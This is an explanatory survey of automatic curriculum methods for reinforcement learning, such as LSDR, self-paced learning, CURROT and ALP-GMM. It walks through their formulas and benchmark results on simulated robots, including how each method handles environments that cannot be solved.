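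However, a Gaussian cannot reproduce the best q derived above. For a uniform prior over one parameter, the Gaussian that minimises KL(p‖q) has the same mean and variance as the prior. Even with a very large α, the generator would pick values at the centre of the range about 4.5 times as often as values at its edges, and about 8% of its draws would fall outside the range. Tiboni and colleagues point out that minimising KL(p‖q) is equivalent to fitting q by maximum likelihood, and they use this to explain why, in their tests, LSDR's Gaussians settled at intermediate entropy. Putting q first in the divergence leads to a different family of methods, which move step by step towards a target distribution.

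### The ranges that LSDR found

Mozifian and colleagues tested LSDR on two simulated robots, the one-legged hopper and the half-cheetah, a two-dimensional runner with two legs. In the single-parameter experiments, q started out equal to p, so the generator had to narrow it. In the Gaussian experiments, q started as a narrow distribution centered on the middle of the prior, with a tenth of the prior's variance.

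The single-parameter distributions settled after about 1,500 rounds. The researchers summarised each one by fitting a uniform distribution to it and reporting the endpoints. The last column below gives the width of the fitted range as a percentage of the prior's width.

| Robot and parameter | Prior range | Range after training | Width kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, torso size | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0.0015 to 0.09 | 30% |
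| Hopper, density | 10 to 5,000 | 400 to 4,000 | 72% |
| Hopper, friction | −3 to 10 | −3 to 3 | 46% |
| Hopper, joint damping | −10 to 30 | −1 to 26 | 68% |
| Half-cheetah, torso size | −0.1 to 2.0 | 0.055 to 0.52 | 22% |
| Half-cheetah, density | 10 to 5,000 | 285 to 2,420 | 43% |
| Half-cheetah, friction | −3 to 10 | 0.65 to 4.39 | 29% |
| Half-cheetah, joint damping | −10 to 30 | −1.65 to 12.9 | 36% |

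For the hopper, these ranges closely matched the settings in which ordinary reinforcement learning could find a working policy from scratch. This is good evidence that the generator had located most of the solvable region, at least as far as another learning algorithm could identify it. Fitted ranges don't show how evenly the generator sampled within them, so a distribution that strongly favored easy settings could have the same endpoints as a flat one.

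The hopper's torso range was also repeatable. Over seven runs, the lower end averaged 0.0009 (standard deviation 0.0016) and the upper end averaged 0.093 (standard deviation 0.0034). Each bin was 0.003 wide, so the runs typically agreed to within about one bin. Mozifian and colleagues also say that LSDR is insensitive to the initial distribution. The runs are weaker evidence for that, because repeating the same experiment mainly tests the influence of chance.

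LSDR's reported total was about 12 million simulation steps, compared with 4 billion for the exhaustive grid. That total equals 3,000 rounds of 4,000 steps, so it appears to leave out the 10 measurement episodes in each round. If each episode lasted 1,000 steps, the usual limit for these simulated robots, the measurements would add 30 million steps and bring the total to 42 million, still only about a hundredth of the grid's. The grid gives the best return found at each setting, while LSDR gives one policy and a distribution.

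### Whether the learner benefited

Mozifian and colleagues compared LSDR with training on the fixed prior to find out whether the narrower distribution helped the learner. They continued training the resulting policies in test environments and recorded their performance at the start and the level they eventually reached. For torso size, they reported averages over 50 environments, separately for a "reasonable" range in which the robot could move forward and a "hard" range in which the policy failed.

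| Robot | Reasonable torso sizes | Hard torso sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 2.0 |

LSDR gave better starting and final performance in the reasonable ranges and slightly worse performance in the hard ones. The researchers attribute the poor results there mainly to settings that no policy could solve. A successful hopper earned a total reward of at least 2,500, and even policies trained from scratch failed to move successfully in most of the hard range.

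LSDR had concentrated its training on almost the same range as the hopper's reasonable range. If q was roughly uniform over its final range, about 90% of LSDR's later episodes fell within the reasonable range, compared with 27% under the fixed prior. Some of LSDR's advantage must therefore come from more relevant practice. That is a benefit of dropping impossible environments, but the comparison does not show how much those environments also harmed learning.

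The choice of test range affects any reported success rate, and only a test on the full prior measures coverage. *LSDR*, melfm's public code for the method, lets users test a policy on the full prior, with a warning that many sampled settings will not be solvable, or on the learned distribution, which will "hopefully" contain only solvable ones.

Giving the policy the environment parameters as an extra input improved its performance under both the fixed and the learned distributions. A simulator can supply these parameters, but they are usually unknown on a real robot, so an engineer would have to estimate them or search for values that make the policy work.

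### Training on the worst runs

The objective favours environments with high returns, including ones the learner mastered early. To reduce this bias, Mozifian and colleagues combined LSDR with EPOpt, the method of Rajeswaran and colleagues. In each round they drew 100 environments from q, ran the policy once in each, and updated it using only the 10 lowest-reward runs.

The hopper's final range of torso sizes widened to about 0 to 0.14, whereas the upper end was about 0.09 under ordinary training. With the same worst-case method, learning the distribution also made training faster than using the fixed prior and slightly improved final performance on torso sizes from 0.01 to 0.09.

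The formula for the best q may explain why the range grew. The generator gives more probability to environments with higher returns, and the learner practices mostly on its worst runs. That practice can raise returns in environments where the learner does poorly, so a hard environment can enter the curriculum once the learner starts to improve in it.

The wider range includes torso sizes between 0.10 and 0.14, which the researchers had labelled hard. If many of those settings were solvable, ordinary LSDR had discarded useful environments; if not, the worst-case version had let impossible ones back in. Mozifian and colleagues interpret the change as a reduction in bias towards high rewards, but the wider range alone cannot show which explanation is right. That would require training separate policies at those sizes or finding successful runs there.

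### What counts as solvable

Some of the final ranges contain values that make no physical sense. The hopper's range includes every negative friction coefficient in its prior, down to −3, while the half-cheetah's includes none. Both robots' ranges include some negative joint damping, which would add energy to a moving joint instead of removing it as ordinary damping does.

LSDR has no information about physics apart from the returns. If the simulator accepts a negative coefficient and the robot still moves forward, the generator treats that setting like any other good one. The experiments therefore support claims only about which environments are solvable in the simulator. A researcher who cares about real robots still has to set bounds that exclude physically impossible values.

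The opposite error can occur when a robot succeeds at the task but earns a low return. Mozifian and colleagues used one reward function for every setting and acknowledged that a successful policy's rewards might vary in scale between settings. For example, a heavy hopper might move forward reliably but slowly. LSDR would then give it less practice than a light, fast one, although both had solved the task.

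Another limitation is that the penalty weight, α, has to be tuned. Mozifian and colleagues searched for a value, and the calculation for standardised returns shows why a single value may not suit every task. Tiboni and colleagues later tuned α separately for each task when they reran LSDR, and Curtis and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 2.0. The search takes extra computation and requires a way to judge the resulting policies, typically by their success on the prior.

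LSDR was meant to prepare policies for real robots, but the original experiments didn't use any. Later researchers tested it on real arms as a baseline for their own methods. It succeeded in 14 of 30 box-pushing trials for Tiboni and colleagues and 5 of 10 gear insertions for Curtis and colleagues.

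## 2019–2026: moving step by step toward a target distribution

In LSDR, the pull toward the wide prior stays equally strong throughout training. *Self-Paced Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, Belousov and colleagues, also 2019) proposed a pull that starts at zero and grows. Its p is a *target distribution*, the mix of environments the learner should handle by the end of training. This can be as broad as LSDR's prior or as narrow as one difficult task. The generator starts with environments where the learner already does well and moves toward p as the learner improves.

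The idea comes from *self-paced learning*, a method for training on a fixed set of labelled examples. Its original version trains only on examples where the model's error is below a threshold, which it gradually raises. Klink, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this version fails if the weights on the examples must sum to 1, as probabilities do. All the weight then goes to the single example with the lowest error. This is the same collapse that the success reward causes, and a KL penalty prevents it.

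### The penalty and its best distribution

Self-paced reinforcement learning maximises

E[ J_z(π) ] − α KL(q‖p), with z drawn from q

A standard algorithm improves the policy on environments drawn from q, then the generator adjusts q while the policy stays fixed, and the two steps repeat. Unlike LSDR's objective, this one averages returns over q and uses q as the first argument of the divergence.

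Suppose again that the learner is frozen and that q can take any shape. Raising q(z) slightly changes the objective at the rate

J(z) − α ln( q(z)/p(z) ) − α

As in the derivation for LSDR, this rate must be the same for every environment at the maximum. It follows that ln(q/p) equals J/α plus a constant, and therefore

q(z) = p(z) e^(J(z)/α) / Σ p(z′) e^(J(z′)/α)

The table compares this with LSDR's best distribution in the four-environment example, using raw returns.

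| α | Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Self-paced | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | LSDR | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | Self-paced | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | LSDR | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

LSDR and the self-paced generator behave fairly similarly at α = 0.5, but at α = 0.1 only the self-paced generator comes close to collapse. LSDR adds α to each return, so a small α changes the ratios between environments only modestly. The self-paced formula divides by α inside an exponential, so the ratio between easy and hard environments grows from 5 at α = 0.5 to about 3,000 at α = 0.1.

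A practical advantage of the exponential is that adding the same number to every return leaves q unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. Subtracting the mean return therefore has no effect here, whereas under LSDR it could push environments to exactly zero.

Klink and colleagues also worked out what these alternating updates do to the learner. If l is the learner's loss on a task, the procedure minimises the average over p of

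α (1 − e^(−l/α))

This quantity levels off at α, so small improvements on a task whose loss l is well above α get almost no weight. The weight is e^(−l/α). With α = 0.1, a task with a loss of 0.1 has a weight of 0.37 and a task with a loss of 0.9 has a weight of 0.0001. With α = 1, the weights are 0.90 and 0.41. Early in training, when α is small, tasks the learner fails at have almost no effect on training, whether they are hard or impossible. Both kinds gain weight as α rises.

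### Raising α and limiting each step

For the first few iterations α is zero, so the generator simply looks for environments with high returns. After that, Klink, Belousov and colleagues set

α = ζ × (average return under q) / KL(q‖p)

where ζ is a constant that the researcher chooses. A better learner raises the numerator, and a distribution closer to the target lowers the denominator. Either change increases α.

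The denominator lets the curriculum advance even when the learner does not improve. With ζ = 1, the distribution for α = 0.1 in the table has an average return of 0.89 and a divergence from the target of 1.29, so the rule raises α to 0.69. The best distribution for that α has an average return of 0.56 and a divergence of only 0.14, which raises α to about 4.1. At that point the four probabilities are 0.28, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.23, although the learner has learned nothing. With ζ = 0.2, the generator would stall with about 90% of episodes in the easy environment until the learner improved. This is consistent with Klink and colleagues' finding that small values of ζ slowed progress toward the target, while large values advanced the curriculum regardless of the learner's competence.

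A 2021 version of the method replaced the schedule with a floor on performance. The generator minimises KL(q‖p) while keeping the average return under q above a chosen value. If the return drops below the floor, the distribution stays fixed until the learner recovers. Over 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm, final rewards did not differ significantly between the two versions, but learners usually reached them sooner with the floor. In one case, the learner needed 59 iterations instead of 134 to reach a set reward.

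Both versions also limit how far q can move in one update:

KL(q_new‖q_old) ≤ ε

This limit entered the 2019 algorithm as a numerical fix, because the formulas became unstable when α was small. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to neural-network policies and to any standard learning algorithm, and there the limit has a more important job. The generator estimates the return under a proposed distribution from K episodes it has already drawn from the old one:

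(1/K) Σ [ q_new(z_k) / q_old(z_k) ] V(z_k)

V is the learner's own prediction of its return. If an environment had a probability of 0.01 and the proposal gives it 0.5, each prediction there counts 50 times, and one overestimate could make that environment half the curriculum. With ε = 0.05, the value in the early experiments, a single update can raise the environment's probability only to about 0.055. The next batch of episodes then shows whether the prediction was right.

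With the limit in force, the best new distribution is a compromise between the old one and the exponential optimum:

q_new ∝ q_old^(1−β) × ( p e^(J/α) )^β

where β lies between 0 and 1 and depends on ε. When α is zero, this reduces to multiplying each old probability by an exponential of the return, which is the rule that produced the collapse in the four-environment table for the success reward. A self-paced curriculum therefore begins with a deliberate, temporary collapse.

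q can still collapse too far. If q is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the limit allows its centre to move by at most σ√(2ε) per update, or about 0.32σ when ε = 0.05, so a very narrow q can barely move. For narrow targets, the researchers had to keep σ above a minimum until q was close to the target.

### Two kinds of projection

If q can take any shape, both KL divergences are smallest when q equals p. They give different answers when q must belong to a family that does not contain p, such as the Gaussians. Minimising KL(q‖p) within the family is called an *I-projection* (for "information"), and minimising KL(p‖q) is called an *M-projection* (for "moment"). Self-paced methods use the I-projection and LSDR uses the M-projection.

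Suppose the target has two peaks, at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The M-projection onto a Gaussian matches the target's mean and variance, giving a curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2, which covers both peaks and the gap between them. The I-projection fits one peak and misses the other, leaving a KL divergence of about ln 2. *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2023) reports this behaviour in a task with two target gates in a wall, where the self-paced Gaussian matched only one of them.

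The M-projection also explains why LSDR's Gaussians stop widening. The best Gaussian has the mean and variance of the prior reweighted by J + α. For a parameter with a uniform prior from 0 to 1 and a learner that always succeeds below 0.5 and always fails above it, the best standard deviation is 0.14 with no penalty and 0.20 with α = 0.1. It never exceeds 0.29, the standard deviation of the prior, however large α becomes.

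When p is uniform, the self-paced penalty falls as the entropy of q rises, so q keeps flattening as α increases. But q must stay within the range of p. An ordinary Gaussian always places some probability outside that range, where p is zero, which makes the penalty infinite. Tiboni and colleagues therefore used bounded Beta distributions for their self-paced baseline. Their own method maximises entropy subject to a required success rate.

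### Gates and thrown balls

In the main test from 2019, a simulated point has to pass through a gate in a wall to reach a goal on the other side. The environment parameters are the gate's position and width. One target distribution covered many gates, and another was concentrated on a very narrow gate far to one side. Klink and colleagues found that methods trained directly on the narrow target settled on a poor solution. Because the reward depends on distance to the goal, a policy can earn some reward by moving up to the wall and staying there. The self-paced generator first chose wide gates directly in front of the goal, then shifted to the target, and most of its 40 runs avoided the poor solution.

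The 2021 experiments used neural-network policies and added a robot arm that had to catch a thrown ball. The table shows the average final reward over 20 runs with the PPO algorithm. In the three-parameter version of the gate task, the generator also controls friction.

| Curriculum | Gate, 2 parameters | Gate, 3 parameters | Ball catching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced | 8.94 | 8.45 | 53.9 |
| ALP-GMM | 5.23 | 2.43 | 46.5 |
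| Florensa and colleagues' goal generator | 1.63 | 0.66 | 42.6 |
| Uniformly random | 2.49 | 0.67 | not tested |
| Target only | 2.37 | 2.40 | 22.1 |

ALP-GMM is a generator that favours tasks on which the learner's return is changing quickly. Adding friction halved its reward but made no significant difference to the self-paced method. Part of the self-paced method's advantage is that it is given the gate that matters, whereas its rivals cover the whole space of gates, and the relevant part of that space shrinks as parameters are added. The results also depend on the learning algorithm. With Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the rewards on the two-parameter gate were 5.67 for the self-paced method, 5.11 for ALP-GMM and 4.99 for random gates, with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8.

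Ball catching is a fairer comparison because its target covers a wide range of throws. The generator started with the full target distribution and an arm that held its position. It narrowed the distribution to balls that arrived near the hand, then widened it again. All the curricula taught the arm to catch, and their rewards were much closer together. Klink and colleagues found this surprising because their generator is not designed to avoid tasks that the learner mastered long ago.

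### Curricula that skip the middle

A curriculum should pass through tasks of intermediate difficulty, but the KL divergence does not require this because it compares probabilities one environment at a time, regardless of which environments resemble each other. In 2023, Klink and colleagues raised this objection to their own earlier method.

Suppose there are five environments, A to E, ordered from easiest to hardest. The starting distribution gives A 96%, the target gives E 96%, and each gives the other four environments 1% apiece. The compromise formula above multiplies powers of the two distributions. Halfway along, it gives A and E 43% each and B, C and D about 4% each, so the learner moves from the easiest task to the hardest with very little practice in between. If both distributions were Gaussians of equal width, the same formula would produce a Gaussian midway between them, which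 is why the problem was not apparent under the earlier restriction to Gaussians.

The performance floor has a similar weakness because it applies only to average performance. Suppose the target gives 97% to the hard environment from the earlier example and 1% to each of the other three, and the floor is 0.5. The distribution closest to the target that meets the floor is 48% easy, 5% medium, 47% hard and 0.3% impossible. The generator hardly uses the medium environment, even though that environment has a success rate of exactly 0.5 and would meet the floor on its own.

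Their replacement uses *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving probability from one place to another as efficiently as possible. The researcher supplies a distance between environments. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is then the square root of the smallest average squared distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other. In the five-environment example, the midpoint under this distance puts more than 90% of the probability on C.

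The new method, CURROT, minimises the Wasserstein distance from q to the target, and it requires every environment in q to have a return of at least δ. Because this floor applies to each environment separately, easy tasks can't compensate for impossible ones. In practice, the generator works with a few hundred sample environments, and each update has four steps:

1. Estimate the learner's return in and around each sample from recent successes and failures nearby.
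2. Draw environments from the target and pair each with a current sample, keeping the total squared distance as small as possible.
3. Move each sample toward its partner, but by no more than a distance ε and only to places where the estimated return is at least δ.
4. If no such place exists, return the sample to an environment where the learner has succeeded, and try again from there.

Klink and colleagues compared CURROT with GRADIENT, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2022. GRADIENT fixes the whole path from the starting distribution to the target in advance, and the learner's average return determines only how fast the generator moves along it.

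In one test, the learner had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a box, and the generator could choose among 81,920 starting situations. Both methods produced a good policy in all 20 runs. Training directly on the target succeeded in only some runs, and the three other curriculum methods learned more slowly than direct training.

These results depend on a good distance measure. In a maze with a long wall, CURROT reached an average return of 0.62 and GRADIENT 0.60 when distance was the length of the shortest walkable path. With straight-line distance, under which two points on opposite sides of the wall count as close, their returns were 0 and 0.01.

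CURROT can also collapse. Its samples cluster at the edge of the learner's ability, and in the maze they sometimes converged on a single goal. With the distance between two goals defined as the difference in the returns an optimal policy could earn at them, CURROT scored 0. Requiring an entropy of at least 0.5 raised the score to 0.45, apparently because more varied goals sometimes helped the learner generalise. A generator with a fixed target can therefore still need a separate term to keep its goals varied.

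### Closed-form updates for Gaussians

Gaussian curricula have remained in use because they are simple. *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Sahraei Ardakani and Song, 2026) keeps the performance floor and the step limit but removes the numerical search that earlier versions ran at every update. It approximates the objective and the limits with simple polynomials, which give direct formulas for the new mean and spread. The mean moves toward the sampled environments with the highest returns when the learner is below the floor, and toward the target when the learner is above it.

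The variant differs from its predecessors in two other ways. Its q keeps a fixed covariance pattern based on the target's and learns only one scale for each parameter, so it has fewer numbers to fit. Its divergence puts the target first, as LSDR's does. When the target is itself a Gaussian, either order leads to the same endpoint, but the new order penalizes an overly narrow curriculum much more along the way. For a q with the target's mean and a tenth of its standard deviation, KL(p‖q) is about 47 and KL(q‖p) is about 1.8.

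| Task | Target only | Earlier self-paced method | Closed-form version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, narrow target | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| Gate, varied positions | 37.5% | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| Lunar lander | 89% | 88% | 90% |
| Ball catching | 7% | 21% | 31% |

These are success rates. The improvement over the earlier self-paced method is clear only for ball catching, where the standard errors are 2 to 2.5 percentage points. On the lunar lander, Sahraei Ardakani and Song describe their method as significantly better than all the others, but their test comparing its reward with the earlier method's gives p = 0.373. The main argument for the new version is that its updates are more stable and require less computation, but their tables show rewards and success rates, not computing time.

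### When the target contains unsolvable tasks

Self-paced learning assumes that the target distribution is worth reaching. Under the original schedule, α grows without limit as q approaches p, so the generator ends up sampling the target exactly, including its unsolvable tasks. If 80% of the tasks in the target are unsolvable, 80% of the final training episodes are wasted.

A floor on the average return stops this but can leave a poor mixture. Suppose 20% of a uniform target is solvable, and the learner always succeeds on a quarter of that part and fails everywhere else. With a floor of 0.5, half the episodes go to tasks the learner has mastered. The rest are spread over all the tasks it fails, in proportion to the target, so 42% of episodes are impossible and only 8% are hard but solvable. Under uniform sampling, those shares would be 80% and 15%, so the curriculum cuts useful practice almost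 in half along with the impossible episodes.

This may help to explain why, according to Klink and colleagues, the earlier self-paced method often did significantly worse than random sampling on the stump tracks of Romac and colleagues. Sahraei Ardakani and Song argue that their version converges to the target if the learner can meet the floor, and otherwise does no worse than training on the target from the start. They did not test this on a target that is mostly unsolvable. The stump tracks have a uniform target, so random sampling there is the same as training on the target. The earlier method's result is therefore a reason to doubt that self-paced methods in general have such a guarantee.

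In another experiment from 2023, Klink and colleagues deliberately used a target distribution that included unsolvable tasks. The learner had to reach points on a map within a given tolerance. The target covered every position at the strictest tolerance, including positions inside walls and others the learner could not reach. The generator could loosen the tolerance to create easier tasks.

The earlier self-paced method spread its Gaussian almost evenly over all positions and tolerances, and still sampled loose tolerances at the end of training. No Gaussian could cover the reachable positions at high precision without also covering many unreachable ones. GRADIENT followed a fixed path and tightened the tolerance everywhere, so the share of impossible tasks grew during training and learning slowed. CURROT tightened the tolerance where the learner could keep up and left it loose for positions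 inside the walls. CURROT had the highest success rate of the curriculum methods, and only a learner trained solely on solvable high-precision tasks did better.

CURROT can do this without knowing which tasks are solvable. A sample paired with an impossible task stops at the nearest point where the learner's return still reaches δ. If most of the target is impossible, most of the samples will gather at the edge of the learner's ability, which may be a useful place to practise. The same rule keeps out any solvable task on which the learner's return does not yet reach δ. Such a task can enter the curriculum only if practice on similar, easier tasks raises the learner's return on it, so a solvable task with no easier neighbours within reach may never enter.

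## 2019–2021: measuring what unsolvable environments cost

Self-paced methods need a target distribution, and most also need a return threshold. *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2019) introduced a generator that needs neither. It starts with only an upper and lower bound for each parameter and favours environments where the learner's results are changing. The researchers widened the bounds in steps, which made more of the environments impossible, and measured how much the learner's performance fell.

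### Following the learner's progress

*Learning progress* is the change in a learner's results on a task during training. Suppose that the success rates in the four-environment example move from 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 to 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Progress is 0.1 in the medium environment, 0.2 in the hard one, and zero in both the mastered and the impossible ones, so a generator that follows progress avoids those two. It should also switch to other environments when the learner stops improving. Portelas and colleagues criticised generators that target intermediate difficulty, such as that of Florensa and colleagues, because a learner may keep succeeding half the time without improving.

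Their method uses *absolute* learning progress (ALP), which ignores the direction of the change. If practice elsewhere makes the success rate in the easy environment fall from 0.9 to 0.6, its progress becomes 0.3 and the generator returns to it. They estimate progress from just two episodes:

ALP = | r_new − r_old |

Here r_new is the total reward in the latest episode, and r_old is the total reward in the earlier episode with the most similar parameters. The generator, ALP-GMM (for "Gaussian mixture model"), works as follows:

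1. Draw 250 environments uniformly at random. After each episode, calculate its ALP and store the parameters and reward in a permanent history.
2. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the latest 250 episodes, treating each episode as a point whose coordinates are its parameters and its ALP. Try mixtures of 2 to 10 curves and keep the one that best balances accuracy against simplicity.
3. Draw 20% of the next 250 environments uniformly at random. For each of the others, pick a curve with probability proportional to its average ALP, then draw the parameters from that curve.
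4. Record the results as in step 1, fit a new mixture and repeat.

Because the choice of curve is proportional, a region with slightly more progress than another gets only slightly more practice. Under the success reward, the same small advantage would eventually give that region every episode. The random draws, which make up 20% of episodes, let the generator detect when a neglected region has become learnable or the learner has forgotten it. But if 80% of the environments within the bounds are unsolvable, these draws waste at least 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all episodes, compared with 80% under uniform sampling.

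The difference in reward between two episodes is a noisy measure of progress. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the success rate stays at s, two episodes differ with probability 2s(1 − s). A learner that was not improving would have an average ALP of 0.18, 0.5, 0.18 and 0 in the four environments. With one Gaussian for each environment, ALP-GMM would draw them about 22%, 52%, 22% and 5% of the time. That is a reasonable curriculum, but it reflects unpredictability rather than progress. The quantity 2s(1 − s) is twice the learnability score that later generators use deliberately. Average ALP would also be 0.5 whether an environment's success rate had risen from 0.1 to 0.5 or stayed at 0.5. Averaging over many episodes does not remove this error, because ALP takes the absolute value of each difference before the averaging.

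The estimate can also lag. If the most similar earlier episode dates from the start of training, a high ALP may reflect an improvement that finished long ago.

Portelas and colleagues compared ALP-GMM with two older methods that are less sensitive to chance differences between episodes. RIAC divides the parameter space into boxes and compares the total reward of the oldest and newest episodes in each box. Covar-GMM also fits bell curves, but it favours those where reward rises over time within the latest 250 episodes, so it ignores forgetting and slow changes.

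### Raising the stumps

The main experiments used the stump tracks described earlier, with average stump heights from 0 to 3. The researchers then raised the maximum average to 4 and to 5 but kept the same 50 test tracks, none with an average height above 3. The table shows the percentage of test tracks that the standard two-legged walker mastered after 20 million steps, averaged over 32 runs.

| Generator | Heights up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 |
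|---|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 39.6 | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Covar-GMM | 33.3 | 27.6 | 24.1 |
| RIAC | 32.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| Uniformly random | 18.2 | 17.4 | 12.6 |

Portelas and colleagues did not report what share of each range was unsolvable. Romac and colleagues later estimated that almost 80% of tracks were unsolvable for heights up to 9, which allows a rough estimate for the smaller ranges. If the same tracks are solvable in every case, the unsolvable share is about 40% for heights up to 3, 55% up to 4 and 64% up to 5. A perfect learner would then master only about 60% of the test tracks.

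ALP-GMM scored highest at every height. The researchers also called it the most robust, because its drop from 39.6% to 34.3% was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). But runs varied so much that the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about 12 percentage points. Random sampling lost almost the same number of points as ALP-GMM, although that was a larger fraction of its score. RIAC and Covar-GMM had clearer losses, of 9 to 12 points.

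Changing the robot's body also changes how many tracks are solvable. A larger, four-legged walker mastered nearly every test track with random sampling and with all three progress-based generators, which left little room for a curriculum to help. With a two-legged walker whose legs were half the normal length, 31 of 32 random-sampling runs ended with no test tracks mastered. ALP-GMM runs mastered an average of 14.9% of test tracks, Covar-GMM runs 10.6% and RIAC runs 8.6%, but 13, 15 and 19 of these runs, respectively, also ended with none mastered.

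A hand-made curriculum that began with low, widely spaced stumps did best for the short-legged walker, with just over 20%. For the standard walker, it led early in training but finished significantly below ALP-GMM, because the learner forgot the easier tracks as the curriculum moved its narrow range toward the hardest ones. Prior knowledge of where to start helped when most tracks were impossible, but the generator also needed to detect forgetting later in training.

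### TeachMyAgent

In *TeachMyAgent*, Romac and colleagues compared progress-based methods with generators that need more information, such as automatic domain randomization (ADR), which starts from a single task and widens the parameter ranges when the learner succeeds at their edges. In the mostly infeasible test, stump heights went up to 9. In the mostly trivial test, they ranged from −3 to 3, but negative values counted as zero, so half the parameter space produced almost flat tracks.

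The researchers ran each test with different amounts of expert knowledge. The table shows the percentage of 100 test tracks mastered with and without an *easy start*, an initial distribution centered on flat tracks. In both cases, the researchers supplied a reward threshold for success to the methods that needed one.

| Generator | Mostly infeasible | With easy start | Mostly trivial | With easy start |
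|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 43.5 | 48.4 | 43.0 | 44.3 |
| Covar-GMM | 31.2 | 38.2 | 42.0 | 39.6 |
| Racanière and colleagues' generator | 25.3 | 28.2 | 35.5 | 33.7 |
| RIAC | 20.5 | 25.2 | 21.3 | 22.1 |
| Florensa and colleagues' goal generator | 12.7 | 39.7 | 38.4 | 45.6 |
| ADR | 7.8 | 45.3 | 22.2 | 32.5 |
| Self-paced | 6.7 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 22.9 |
| Uniformly random | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

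Without an easy start, ADR and the goal generator did worse than random sampling in the mostly infeasible space. With one, both came close to ALP-GMM or beat it in at least one of the two tests. Romac and colleagues attributed the poor self-paced results to a mismatch between the Gaussian target they had given that method and the evenly spread tracks on which they tested the learner.

Random sampling scored 18.0% in both spaces, so filling half the space with trivial tracks was as harmful as making almost 80% of it impossible. In another test, the researchers cut the parameter space, apparently the original one with heights up to 3, into blocks and shuffled them. Random sampling is uniform, so shuffling makes no difference to it, and it scored 30.3%. Each change therefore seems to have lowered its score by about 12 points. Trivial tracks may have done so much damage because the training budget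 counted steps, and walking the length of a flat track can take more steps than falling at the first tall stump.

ALP-GMM's score fell less. It scored 52.1% and 47.1% on the original space, in two sets of runs that differed only by chance, and 43.5% on the mostly infeasible space. These scores are higher than the 2019 scores for the same tracks, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

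In the shuffled space, ADR could not expand its ranges past a strip of impossible tracks to reach solvable ones on the other side, and it scored 17.0% even with an easy start. In another test, the researchers erased everything the learner had learned every 7 million steps. ALP-GMM recovered and finished at 41.6%, while the goal generator scored 9.3%, well below random sampling's 27.8%. The goal generator's store of suitable goals still contained ones chosen for the more capable learner that existed before the erasure.

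### Parkour and the first success

The benchmark's Parkour environment has six parameters, which control the terrain, the water level and the hanging objects that climbers can grasp. Most of its tracks are impossible. In each run, the learner controlled a two-legged walker, a fish or a chimpanzee, and the generator received no information about which. Learners trained with ALP-GMM mastered an average of 26.4% of the test tracks over 48 runs, compared with 23.0% for RIAC, 22.1% for Covar-GMM and 16.9% for random sampling. ADR, which had no reliably easy starting point, scored 6.7%. ALP-GMM was the only generator significantly better than random sampling throughout training.

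The chimpanzee mastered no more than 1% of the tests on average with any generator. Romac and colleagues then narrowed the terrain settings and removed the water, so that more of the tracks were solvable. With random sampling alone and half as many training steps, the chimpanzee mastered over 6% of the tests on average and 30% in the best run. The chimpanzee could therefore learn to climb, but the generators had failed to find tracks on which it could start learning.

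This is a basic limit of learning progress, which cannot single out a hard environment until the learner's results there begin to change. The walkers earn some reward for moving forward, so improvement can show before they complete a track. When a task rewards only success, improvement cannot show until the learner succeeds. Even at a 1% success rate, two attempts have only a 2% chance of producing different results.

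The generator then has to rely on its random draws. A learnable region that fills 1% of the space gets one such draw every 500 episodes, on average, if 20% of episodes are random, and one every 2,000 if 5% are. Researchers nevertheless reduced the percentage of random episodes in later work. Portelas, Romac and colleagues (2020) found in *Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning* that 10% worked better than 20%, and Romac and colleagues chose 5% after testing four values from 5% to 30%. Those tests used the original stump tracks, so they do not show that 5% is enough when nearly every environment is impossible.

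Portelas and colleagues suspected that random episodes also harmed the learner by cluttering its training data. They trained the short-legged walker with ALP-GMM, recorded the regions where it had made progress, and then restarted it from scratch. In the second run, the generator combined those regions with new ones found by ALP-GMM and drew only 2% of environments at random. The walker mastered 19.0% of the test tracks, significantly more than with ordinary ALP-GMM and close to the 20.1% with a hand-made curriculum.

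### Later tests

Klink and colleagues reported in 2023 that CURROT scored highest in both the mostly infeasible and mostly trivial spaces of the benchmark without expert knowledge, although its lead over ALP-GMM was significant in only one case. They used the 2021 scores for the older methods instead of running them again. They also had to add a random search for environments where the learner already reached the required return, because starting from the uniform distribution led to poor learning. A method that uses a target distribution can therefore do well on this benchmark, even though the self-paced method failed in 2021.

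Other evidence is mixed. *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes a modified ALP-GMM that reached a score similar to the original's on the walker sooner, but the modified version had only three runs and the original had ten. Schraner (2022), in *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning*, tested a progress-based generator on simulated football. The generator was one of the two worst baselines and failed on the full 11-a-side game, as did uniform sampling.

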